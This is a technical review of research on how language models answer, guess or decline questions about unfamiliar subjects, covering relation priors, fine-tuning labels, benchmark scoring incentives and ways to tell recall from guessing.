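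Chan and colleagues also trained small models with 163 million parameters on natural text selected to mention all countries about equally often. This made the early preference for frequent names much weaker, which is good evidence that unequal frequencies help cause the preference, although the selection also changed the topics in the training data. With the usual unequal frequencies, the preference faded during training but never disappeared, and the models remained more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country.

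These results fit the idea that models learn simple frequencies before facts. But a preference for France over Brazil in such a comparison depends on how often each name appears in text overall, and the question contains both possible answers, so the preference is not a relation prior.

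## What decides whether an unfamiliar subject gets a common answer, an invented one or a refusal?

Zucchet and colleagues' biography models were overconfident about people they had never seen, whereas most of the networks that Kang and colleagues studied in 2023 moved towards the answer that would be best without knowing the input. Kang and colleagues' explanation also suggests what could prevent this shift, and how training could replace a common answer with a refusal.

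### When the signal from the input fades

Kang and colleagues write a network, from some layer onwards, as

$$f(x) = g(\sigma(W\phi(x) + b))$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector that the earlier layers produce from the input $x$, $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a vector of constants called biases, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $g$ is the rest of the network. Training tunes $W$ to the few directions in which the training inputs vary. The vector for an unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so $W\phi(x)$ is smaller, and the signal weakens further in each later layer. If none of it were left, the output would be $g(\sigma(b))$, the same for every input.

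Kang and colleagues calculated this constant output for networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, and found it was close to the best constant answer. For a network trained with cross-entropy, the best constant answer is the share of each label in the training data, which is the counterpart of a relation prior.

One of their exceptions resembles a name-cue guess. A network that estimated ages from photographs of faces moved towards its constant answer when the photographs were blurry. Speckled noise moved it away from that answer, making the vectors grow and the estimated ages rise, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar name could mislead a language model in the same way if part of it resembles something the model has learned.

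Only one of the eight datasets contained text, and the network classified Amazon reviews instead of writing answers. A question about an unknown person is also only partly unfamiliar, because the words for the relation are ordinary. If a language model worked like these networks, the subject's signal would weaken while the relation heads kept adding their usual amounts, which would produce relation-prior fallback. This prediction is an extrapolation from image networks.

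The best constant answer also depends on what the network was trained to do. In another experiment, a network had to assign an image to one of ten classes or abstain. It earned 1 point for the right class, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. Naming the same class every time earns an average of $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ points, so the best constant choice is to abstain. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, since its training labels did not include that option.

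### Labels on unfamiliar training examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, applied this idea to fine-tuning, in which developers train an already pretrained model on examples of the answers they want. Some of these examples involve facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Memorising each one is hard, but the model can still lower its loss by learning what the answers to such questions usually look like. The best "blind guess" of this kind is

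$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The guess $P$ does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues' hypothesis is that a model learns this guess in fine-tuning and returns to it when a new question is unfamiliar.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B by changing the labels on unfamiliar examples and keeping the rest of the training the same. One test used MMLU, a collection of exam questions with options A to D. They trained one model on answers spread evenly over the four letters. For a second model, they kept the familiar examples evenly spread but labelled half the unfamiliar ones B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even split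 over the four letters, while the second's approached half B and half C.

An MMLU example counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%. That cut-off is high, so the model probably knew something about many of the "unfamiliar" examples, but the labels still determined its guess.

The other test used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Kang and colleagues counted an example as unfamiliar if the pretrained model got it wrong in more than six of twelve attempts. A model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" as the label on unfamiliar examples, increasingly gave that reply instead. A third model was trained with just as many "I don't know" labels, but on examples chosen without regard to familiarity, and how often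 it gave that reply did not depend on how familiar the question was. The number of refusals in the training data therefore mattered less than which questions had them as labels.

The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring the answers it generates. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. In one condition, abstaining also scored −3, so it was worse than guessing at random among four letters, which averaged $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points. In the other condition, abstaining scored 0. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed in the first condition and abstained in the second.

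Kang and colleagues also studied longer answers, for which "I don't know" is too crude. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write one-sentence biographies and plot summaries, then trained it further with a reward model, a second network that estimates how many stated facts are true. A reward model can also lack knowledge of a subject, and one trained on answers from GPT-3.5 scored statements about unfamiliar subjects far too high. The researchers trained a more cautious reward model on answers written by Llama 2 7B. This reward model and Llama 2 7B started from the same pretrained network, so subjects unfamiliar to one were unfamiliar to the other, and most of the training answers about those subjects had low scores.

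| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia sentences | 47% | 45% |
| Plus the ordinary reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Plus the cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The cautious reward made the answers less specific. Asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the model trained only on Wikipedia sentences described a small, yellow, furry dog and a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer and wrong only about the "short films". A model that knows little about a subject can also give a vague answer.

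These experiments show that fine-tuning can determine whether a model guesses or refuses. They provide less evidence about whether the guess is typical of the *relation*, because the formula uses the same blind guess for every question. "Half B and half C" is one distribution of answers for a whole exam, whereas relation-prior fallback needs a different distribution for each relation, such as profession or capital. Kang and colleagues could have tested this on TriviaQA, but they counted only whether the answers were right, wrong or "I don't know".

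### 3,000 questions about invented subjects

Lu and colleagues compared relations directly with SyntHal, a test covering 15 relations with 200 invented subjects each. Its questions include which country a made-up landmark is in and who runs a made-up company. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible real matches for only five of the 3,000 questions, all about superheroes. Since the subjects don't exist, any specific answer is a guess, and the right response is to decline.

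Lu and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models (models fine-tuned to follow requests) to answer with "a single short phrase", and always took the most probable answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the replies into guesses and refusals, and its labels matched human labels in all 200 cases they checked.

Their hypothesis concerns the shape of each relation inside the network. Let $s$ be the vector for a subject in a middle layer and $o$ the vector for its true answer in a late layer. For each relation $r$, Lu and colleagues took three quarters of a set of real facts and fitted an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset:

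$$\hat{o} = W_r s + b_r$$

They then measured how well the map worked on the remaining quarter of the facts:

$$\Delta\cos = \text{mean}\left[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\right]$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score measures how much using the map improves on leaving the subject's vector unchanged. Lu and colleagues call relations with high scores linear, and they expected models to produce answers more easily for these relations, even without knowing the subject.

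The examples fit this idea. The relation between a landmark and its country scored 0.94, and a model answered "United States" for Tedoso Hall. The relation between a star and its constellation scored 0.92, and a model answered "Scorpius" for Bolo-03459. The relation between a company and its chief executive scored only 0.62, and a model invented the name Golan Vekstein.

| Model | Questions answered | Correlation of linearity with answering | Correlation of linearity with plausible wrong answers |
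|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 63.5% | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 0.60 | 0.82 |

All four models answered more often when the relation was more linear. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 15 relations. For Gemma, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.19 to 0.95.

For the last column, Lu and colleagues collected 13,960 wrong answers about real subjects and used a model with web search to judge whether each was a plausible value for its relation. "France" would be plausible for any question that asks for a country, even if it is the wrong country. Of the wrong answers, 81% were plausible, and the share was higher for more linear relations.

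Part of this second result may come from the definition of "plausible", which excludes people who don't exist. For example, one model named "Salomon Menuhin" as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, and the answer counts as implausible for this reason. A model can easily make up a father but is unlikely to make up a country, so relations with a fixed list of answers have an advantage.

Invented names may also come from something like fallback. A model writes a name one token at a time, and each token can be a common choice given the ones before it, even when nobody has the full name. In "Salomon Menuhin", the surname comes from the subject, so the model only had to fill in the first name.

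Lu and colleagues don't report how often each answer occurred, so "United States" and "Scorpius" are single examples. When asked for the profession of Busu Bobaka, another model answered "YouTuber", which is very unlikely to be the most common profession in any large collection of people.

### Linearity or a short list of answers?

The number of possible answers could explain these correlations more simply. A relation with few possible answers, such as a country's continent, is easier to guess than one with many, such as a company's chief executive, and it may also be easier to fit with an affine map. Linearity might then predict guessing without contributing to it.

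Lu and colleagues tested this with four measures of how a relation's true answers are distributed in their real facts. One of them, the effective number of answers, is $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy. If all answers are equally common, this equals the number of answers. For the earlier example of four professions with an entropy of 1.32 nats, it is about 3.7. They first predicted each model's rate of answering from one of these measures, allowing for the models' different averages, and then added linearity. The table gives the adjusted $R^2$, the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for, corrected for the number of predictors.

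| Measure of the relation's answers | Without linearity | With linearity | $p$-value for linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer | 0.516 | 0.646 | 0.00001 |
| Evenness (normalised entropy) | 0.516 | 0.646 | 0.000001 |
| Number of different answers (log) | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.022 |
| Effective number of answers (log) | 0.614 | 0.646 | 0.088 |

Once the prediction includes the effective number of answers, linearity adds only 0.033 and is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. The other $p$-values may also be too small, because the calculation treats the 60 data points as independent even though they come from four models tested on the same 15 relations.

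However, the table also supports linearity. When linearity is included, the prediction reaches 0.646 with any of the four measures. The effective number of answers is then no more useful than the share of the most common answer, which was a much weaker predictor by itself. So linearity seems to account for most of what the number of answers can predict, and perhaps a little more. Lu and colleagues concede that their controls "do not fully disentangle" the two explanations, and 15 relations are too few to do so.

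The most common answer's share predicted models' behaviour only weakly, and this result matters more for relation-prior fallback. If models answered whenever a relation had one dominant value, that value's share should predict their behaviour well, but the length of the list predicted it better. The result isn't decisive, because the shares come from a collection of facts that may not match the models' training text.

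### What the offset could carry

The affine map suggests how a typical answer might arise, although what follows is an interpretation that Lu and colleagues did not test. They fitted the map with a penalty on large values of $W_r$ but none on $b_r$. In such a fit, the offset always equals $\bar{o} - W_r\bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{o}$ are the averages of the subject and answer vectors used in the fit. The map can therefore be written as

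$$\hat{o} = \bar{o} + W_r(s - \bar{s})$$

If a subject's vector is close to the average for its kind, the last term is close to zero and the map returns approximately $\bar{o}$, the average answer vector. Common answers have more weight in this average because they occur in more of the facts. For an unfamiliar landmark whose vector is close to the average for landmarks, the map would return a vector typical of countries, weighted towards the common ones. This resembles the constant output in the image networks, except that each relation has its own constant.

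A simpler version of the map gives this reading some support. It learns only one shift for the relation, which it adds to every subject's vector. Its score predicted answering about as well as the full map's, with correlations of 0.57 for Gemma, 0.64 for Llama, 0.81 for Mistral and 0.60 for Qwen.

If the vectors for all countries are similar, a map that ignored the subject and always returned $\bar{o}$ would also score well on $\Delta\cos$. Another test shows that the subject does matter for facts the models know. An affine map fitted to predict the model's state just before it answers led to the same first token as the full model in 53% to 56% of cases, while always giving the relation's most frequent first token would have matched in only about 20%.

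The main weakness of this interpretation is that nobody applied these maps to the vectors of invented subjects. The average of many country vectors is also not necessarily closest to the most common country, and for chief executives the average may not be close to any real name. That could explain the invented name "Golan Vekstein", but other explanations are possible.

### Instructions and default refusals

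The wording of the instruction had a larger effect than the relation did. Lu and colleagues repeated SyntHal twice, once without the request for a short phrase and once with an instruction to reply "I don't know" unless the model knew the answer. These are the shares of questions the models answered.

| Model | "A single short phrase" | No instruction | Told to admit ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
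| Gemma-7B | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0.0% |

Asking for a short phrase therefore produced many of the guesses. These models nearly always declined when told to, so they must have had some signal that the subjects were unfamiliar. But the test contains only invented subjects, so a model that declined every question would also get 0%. The table therefore doesn't show whether the last instruction made the models refuse questions they could have answered.

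Fine-tuning also affects how often a model answers. The pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 66.5% of the questions, compared with 20.5% for the instruction-tuned version. In the Mistral family, the models with 24 and 123 billion parameters answered 64% and 68% of the questions, more than the 7-billion-parameter model did.

*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* summarises a finding by researchers at Anthropic that features for known entities in Claude 3.5 Haiku suppress a default refusal. In a chat, features that stand for "can't answer" become active for almost any question. When the question names somebody familiar, such as Michael Jordan, the features for that person activate others that signal a known answer, and these switch off the refusal. The unknown name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger this chain, so Haiku declines to say which sport he plays. When the researchers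 gave it the same name in an unfinished sentence outside a chat, it continued with "pickleball".

They also artificially strengthened the known-answer features while asking about Batkin. Haiku then named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. This suggests that an answer of the typical type is already available in the network and that the refusal normally overrides it. But chess and pickleball are not the most common sports, so the example is better evidence for fallback to the right type of answer than to the most common one.

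The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one about image recognition that he did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because of his name. The paper came from his field, so the answer depended on the subject and was not a pure relation-prior guess. If this case is typical, wrong answers should be most common for slightly familiar names, and refusals for completely unfamiliar ones.

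The evidence for this account is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal strength to get clear effects, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Michael Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2, which makes it less likely that the mechanism is limited to one model.

### Scores that reward a guess

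Developers could train models to decline more often, but the usual tests give them a reason not to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that if a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

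The remedy they propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and declining costs nothing, an answer that is right with probability $p$ has an expected score of

$$p - (1 - p)L$$

This is above zero only if $p > L/(1 + L)$. A model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right when the penalty is 1 point, or more than 75% likely when the penalty is 3 points.

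In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried this on four leading models from 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The shares of wrong and declined answers below follow from the paper's published scores. The last two columns give the average score when a wrong answer loses 1 point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty not mentioned | Score, penalty stated |
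|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 are well ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on accuracy alone. When a wrong answer loses 1 point but the question doesn't mention the penalty, Claude overtakes both because it declined far more often. Stating the penalty raised every model's score, so the models did adjust to the stakes, but much too little. When Kalai and colleagues stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

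A developer who looks only at accuracy might also reject a change that makes a model more reliable. In another condition, each model answered twice and declined unless it judged the two answers consistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but also cut accuracy from 71% to 61%.

These results show what the scores reward. We can reasonably infer that developers' use of such scores caused models to guess, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules to test this. The reinforcement-learning experiment on Llama 2 7B comes closest to a direct test, since changing only the reward for abstaining turned guesses into refusals.

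Scoring also has a clearer effect on whether a model answers than on which answer it gives. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Birthdays are spread almost evenly over the year, so there is hardly any common answer to fall back on, and a date drawn from the relation prior looks just like an invented one.

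One theorem in their general theory of errors after pretraining covers arbitrary facts like birthdays, and it assumes that every possible answer is equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its data should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, so the theorem sets no such minimum for them. One profession may be far more common than the others, in which case a blind guess would be right more often than the theorem assumes.

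For such uneven relations, the scoring formula implies that a model that knows only the relation prior should give the most common answer, its best guess, if that answer's share is above $L/(1 + L)$ and otherwise decline. With a penalty of 1 point, it would decline to guess a profession if the most common one, politician, were right for 40% of people. It would answer "Antarctica" to every one of LAMA's questions about continents, because that is right in 72% of cases. With no penalty, it would guess in both cases. SyntHal offers little support for this rule, since the share of the most common answer was a weak predictor of whether its four models answered. But Lu and colleagues did not state any penalties, so they did not test the rule directly.

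## How can recall about a subject be told apart from a guess based on the relation?

When a model says that an obscure politician is a politician, it may be recalling a stored fact or giving the answer it would give about almost anyone. Researchers have six main ways to tell these cases apart, listed in this table roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
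|---|---|---|
| Compare the score with that of the most common answer | One favourite answer per relation explains the whole score | Guesses from names, and the source of any single answer |
| Balance the questions so that all answers are equally common | Credit for favouring common answers | Guesses from names |
| Remove the subject | The relation words alone produce this answer | Guesses from names, and side effects of the altered prompt |
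| Swap the subject for another or an invented one | The answer is the same for any subject or, if the names look alike, for any similar name | Hints in the replacement name |
| Reword the question | An accident of one wording | Favourite answers that survive rewording |
| Measure effects inside the network | The answer bypasses the subject | Whether the network used the fact itself or a related cue |

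Rewording shows little until someone combines it with removing or swapping the subject, because a favourite answer can be as stable as a fact.

### Baselines and balanced questions

The 22.0% baseline for LAMA takes each relation's most common answer from the test itself. When Zhong and colleagues took it from a separate set of Wikidata facts, the score was 17.3%. They also fitted a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method, to those facts. It predicts an answer from the words in the subject's name, and it scored 24.6%.

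On some relations, the classifier beat the most common answer by far more than it did on average. For "member of", the most common answer was right 2.2% of the time and the classifier 59.6%, apparently because the classifier had learned that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. For manufacturers, the figures were 8.9% and 62.0%, since names such as "Chevrolet Impala" contain the answer. A model could therefore beat the most common answer by more than 50 points on some relations without knowing anything about the subjects.

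Balanced tests don't reward models for favouring common answers. BEAR, a balanced test by Wiland and colleagues, has 7,731 questions on 60 relations. In 46 of them, several subjects share each answer, and there are between 5 and 25 possible answers. In the other 14, each answer belongs to only one subject. BEAR scores each candidate sentence, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. This works for answers of any length and always yields an answer of the right type.

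If a model knew a share $k$ of the facts and guessed evenly on the rest, its score would be $k + (1-k) \times 0.047$. By this formula, Llama 2 13B, which scored 66.9%, would have known about 65% of the facts, and BERT-large, which scored 19.9%, would have known about 16%. Both estimates are too high if the models could rule out some options from the subject's name.

Balancing the questions doesn't remove the model's bias toward certain answers. A model may have some information about a subject and still give a common but wrong answer, because the relation alone made that answer much more likely. BEAR counts this as an ordinary mistake.

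### Taking the subject out

A more direct way to test a single answer is to ask the question again without the subject. Cao and colleagues masked the subject, which suits BERT but not models that write text from left to right. Saynova and colleagues replaced it with "He", "She", "It", "The organisation" or "The city". *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) replaces the name with repeated copies of a letter such as "x", matching the number of tokens in the original name so that every other word keeps its position. A pronoun keeps the sentence natural but can carry information, since "She" may change which professions are likely. A row of x's carries no information about the subject, but it resembles very little of the training text.

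Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, averaged the results for three meaningless subjects: "N/A", a question mark and an empty string. Their benchmark, BELIEF, summarises the resulting prompt-only distribution as a bias level:

$$\text{bias level} = 1 - \frac{H}{H_{\max}}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the distribution over the possible answers, and $H_{\max}$ is the entropy if all were equally likely. The bias level is 0 for an even spread and 1 if a single answer has all the probability. For the four invented professions, $H$ is 1.32 nats and $H_{\max}$ is $\ln 4$, or 1.39, so the bias level is 0.05. For the model that put 0.97 on "politician", the bias level is 0.88. Greedy decoding would return "politician" every time in both cases.

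The wording can change this distribution a lot. For the relation "instance of", the probability of "science" averaged 8.30% over all of BELIEF's templates, but it was 52.79% for a template about something containing the subject "as one of its elements". Zhao and colleagues suggest that averaging over many templates reduces the bias. To some extent it must, because the entropy of an average distribution is never lower than the average entropy. The bias level describes only the prompt, so it can't show whether a particular answer depended on the subject.

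Asking a chat model to name a profession may show which one it names by default, but greatly overstate how often it would give that answer for unfamiliar people. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 short requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. Across the categories, the most common answer had an average share of 63%, whereas choosing among the same candidates in proportion to their frequency in text would have given it 12%. In open models with published checkpoints, most of the shift towards these shared answers happened during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. An estimate of the relation prior should therefore keep the form of the original question.

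### A score for what the subject adds

With both probabilities in hand, the natural comparison is

$$\text{score}(a) = \log p(a \mid s, r) - \log p(a \mid r)$$

A score of zero means naming the subject did not change the answer's probability, and a negative score means it made the answer less likely. The score is a form of pointwise mutual information, which *PromptNCE* (2026) describes as measuring how informative two particular items are about each other. Here the two items are a subject and an answer, with the relation held fixed.

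Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.44. How much of that probability comes from the subject depends on which answer it is, as this table of the invented professions shows. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Answer | Relation prior | Score at probability 0.44 | Score at probability 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Footballer | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.39 |
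| Writer | 0.20 | 0.79 | 1.61 |
| Chemist | 0.15 | 1.08 | 1.90 |

The model looks equally confident in "politician" and "chemist", giving each a probability of 0.44. But that is barely higher than the probability "politician" would get for anyone, and almost three times the probability "chemist" would get, so only "chemist" shows much influence from the subject.

As the last column shows, the score for "politician" can never exceed 0.92, because no answer can have a probability above 1. A cut-off of 1.00 would therefore accept the half-supported "chemist" and reject "politician" even when the model gives it a probability of 1.

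Comparing the odds of an answer, $p/(1-p)$, instead of its probability removes this ceiling, because the logarithm of the odds has no upper limit. Log-odds also fit the way a transformer adds up logits. In the earlier example, the subject added 3 to the logit of "chemist", which raised its probability from 0.15 to 0.78 and its log-odds by exactly 3.

Neither version needs the correct answer, so both can be applied to wrong answers. A high score on a wrong answer points to a name-cue guess or a mistaken association with the subject. Relation-prior fallback predicts a score near zero.

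### KaRR

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, built a larger measure on such ratios. They call it KaRR, for Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio:

$$\text{KaRR} = \sqrt{\frac{p(a \mid s, r)}{p(a \mid r)} \times \frac{p(a \mid s, r)}{p(a \mid s)}}$$

The left-hand fraction, the subject ratio, is the log-ratio score without the logarithm. The right-hand fraction, the relation ratio, compares the answer's probability with its probability after the same subject in sentences about other relations. For example, it compares the probability of "playwright" after "Shakespeare works as a" with its probability after phrases such as "Shakespeare married a". This guards against answers that are associated with the subject whatever the relation, such as Chicago for Barack Obama.

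KaRR also avoids the awkward blank. Dong and colleagues estimate $p(a \mid r)$ by averaging the answer's probability over other subjects, as in "Dante worked as a" and "Thomas Edison worked as a". They also combine different names for the same thing, so Shakespeare may appear as the "Swan of Avon", and "dramatist" counts as well as "playwright". Their collection has about 1.4 million such aliases and an average of 5.8 templates for each of 600 relations.

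A fact counts as known if its KaRR exceeds 22. Dong and colleagues chose this cut-off so that the share of facts counted as known for GPT-2 XL matched human judgements on 200 facts. Of 10,691 facts, 12% counted as known for GPT-2 XL and 23% for OPT-175B, a much larger model from Meta. On individual facts, KaRR agreed with human ratings better than simpler methods. Its rank correlation with those ratings (Kendall's tau) was 0.43, compared with 0.32 for the average probability of the answer over several wordings and 0.17 for checking GPT-2 XL's top answer.

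Dong and colleagues tested KaRR against common answers by making false facts. They found GPT-2 XL's top answers for 14 relations when no subject was given, then paired those answers with subjects for which they were wrong. The acceptance rates for true facts can be calculated from the differences published in the paper.

| Method | False facts accepted | True facts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the model's top answer? | 3.8% | 3.8% |
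| Is it among the top ten? | 64.3% | 17.0% |
| Is its average probability high enough? | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| KaRR | 1.9% | 16.9% |

A test that looked at GPT-2 XL's top ten answers accepted false facts almost four times as often as true ones, because the false answers were the ones the model favoured. KaRR accepted true facts about nine times as often as false ones.

For relation-prior fallback, though, the subject ratio is a better measure than KaRR as a whole, because a large relation ratio can make KaRR high even when the subject ratio is 1. Suppose a model knows nothing about a person and gives "politician" its prior probability of 0.40, so the subject ratio is 1. If "politician" has a probability of 1 in 2,000 after the same name in sentences about other relations, the relation ratio is 800 and KaRR is 28, so the guess would count as knowledge. The test with false facts suggests that such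 cases were rare in GPT-2 XL, but it covered only 14 relations.

### Swapping the subject and rewording the question

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to replace the named person, place or thing that a question asks about with a fictional one of the same type. This keeps the sentence natural and leaves every other word unchanged. If the model being tested gives the same answer to both questions, it didn't need a stored fact about the real subject to give that answer. It may still have stored the fact, since a guess can match the stored answer.

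If a subject's name is invented, the model has nothing to recall. For real subjects, researchers have to check the training text. *From Data to Knowledge* counts the sentences that mention both the subject and the answer, but a count of zero doesn't prove that the fact was absent from the training text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed all such sentences from a model's Persian training text, and the model still got many of the facts right in Persian, probably because it connected subjects and answers across sentences. The study therefore removed every mention of the subject in its main experiments.

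Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on one phrase. Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 templates for each of LAMA's 41 relations and measured how often two wordings of a question led to the same answer. Llama-3-8B, with four worked examples in the same template, was right 73% of the time, but only 40% of pairs of answers matched. If every right answer had a single form, at least 53% of pairs would match (0.73 squared), so the measure must count some pairs of correct answers as disagreements, perhaps pairs like "UK" and "Britain".

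They also counted a fact as known if *any* wording produced the right answer, which raised Llama-3-8B's score from 73% to 86%. This can overstate recall, because different wordings favour different answers and a model tested on enough of them will sometimes be right by luck.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured how far the network's internal vector just before the answer moved when they varied the question's wording, format, context and language. They compared this movement with the typical distance between two items of the same kind. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B first answered correctly, it answered those with stable vectors correctly 83.8% of the time under new conditions, compared with 66.3% for those with unstable vectors. The questions included mathematics problems as well as facts.

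Stable answers are more dependable, but a relation's most common answer can also be stable. Shi and colleagues did not test whether changing the subject would change the stable answers.

### PRISM's four scenarios

Saynova and colleagues combined several of these tests in PRISM, a method for building sets of examples that each show one kind of behaviour. It applies three criteria to a model's three most probable next words:

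1. The word must be of the right type, such as a place for a question about a birthplace.
2. The model must be confident, which means that the word is among its top three for at least five wordings of the question.
3. The answer must not rest on a heuristic, or shortcut.

Saynova and colleagues use three filters to detect shortcuts. The first checks whether the answer overlaps with the subject's name. The second asks the model in which city or country the name is common, and flags the answer if it is among the top ten replies. The third replaces the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" and flags the answer if it is among the top ten replies to that prompt, which they call prompt bias. They also use Wikipedia page views from 2019, with a cut-off of 1,000, to estimate whether the model has memorised a fact.

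The criteria define four scenarios. *Generic language modelling* covers ordinary text with no fact to complete. *Guesswork* covers answers of the right type that the model gives for only one wording of the prompt, and all of these are about obscure subjects. *Heuristics recall* covers confident answers about invented subjects that match one shortcut. *Exact fact recall* covers confident, correct answers about better-known subjects that match no shortcut. The table gives the number of examples and, in brackets, the number of different facts.

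| Model | Exact fact recall | Heuristics recall | Guesswork | Generic language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,322 (191) | 8,352 (1,868) | 3,282 (3,181) | 1,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5,481 (580) | 8,414 (1,960) | 2,917 (2,846) | 1,000 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,995 (601) | 9,224 (2,062) | 2,822 (2,220) | 1,000 |

In PRISM, "guesswork" means unstable answers, such as Russia as the origin of Sonar Kollektiv, a record label from Berlin. The everyday word "guess" would also cover a model that always falls back on the same common answer, but PRISM defines such a model as *confident* and classes its answer as heuristics recall, under prompt bias. For example, GPT-2 XL answers that the invented Balo Windhair is a citizen of Canada.

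The filters miss some shortcuts. No filter caught 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident answers about invented subjects. These answers cannot be recall, since the subjects do not exist. The model connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The same filters clean the exact-recall set, so it probably still contains some guesses. It includes Thomas Ong's Singaporean citizenship, which the model may have guessed from his surname, a common one in Singapore.

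PRISM's criteria also cast doubt on earlier research. Of the 1,209 correct GPT-2 XL answers discussed earlier, which come from the CounterFact dataset, about 478, or 40%, are likely recall. Another 510 probably rest on shortcuts, about 193 match no filter but concern subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised, and 28 have no page-view figure. In 22 cases, adding noise to the subject made the model's answer more likely, and 18 of these showed prompt bias. One recurring prompt asked for a religion, and the model always answered "Islam".

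### What happens inside the network

Saynova and colleagues then ran causal tracing on each scenario separately. For exact recall, restoring the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name brought back much of the lost probability, as expected under the standard account of recall. No other scenario showed this clear peak in recovered probability. For guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most.

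They also mixed exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal parts. The average again showed the peak associated with recall, although two thirds of the examples didn't have it. An average over correct answers can therefore look like recall even if most of the answers were not recalled.

Blocking attention gave a similar contrast in GPT-2 XL. When the last token could not attend to the subject, the answer's probability fell by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. The 60% drop that Geva and colleagues found is halfway between recall and guesswork, which fits the suspicion that their examples included both. The 40% drop for guesswork also shows that PRISM's guesses depend considerably on the subject.

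Splitting the heuristics examples by type of bias gives the most useful result for relation-prior fallback. For answers with prompt bias, blocking the subject raised the answer's probability, as one would expect if the relation words produced the answer and the name made it less likely. For answers with name bias, blocking the subject lowered the probability only slightly. This is puzzling, since a guess from a name has to use the name, but information about the name may have reached the last token by another route.

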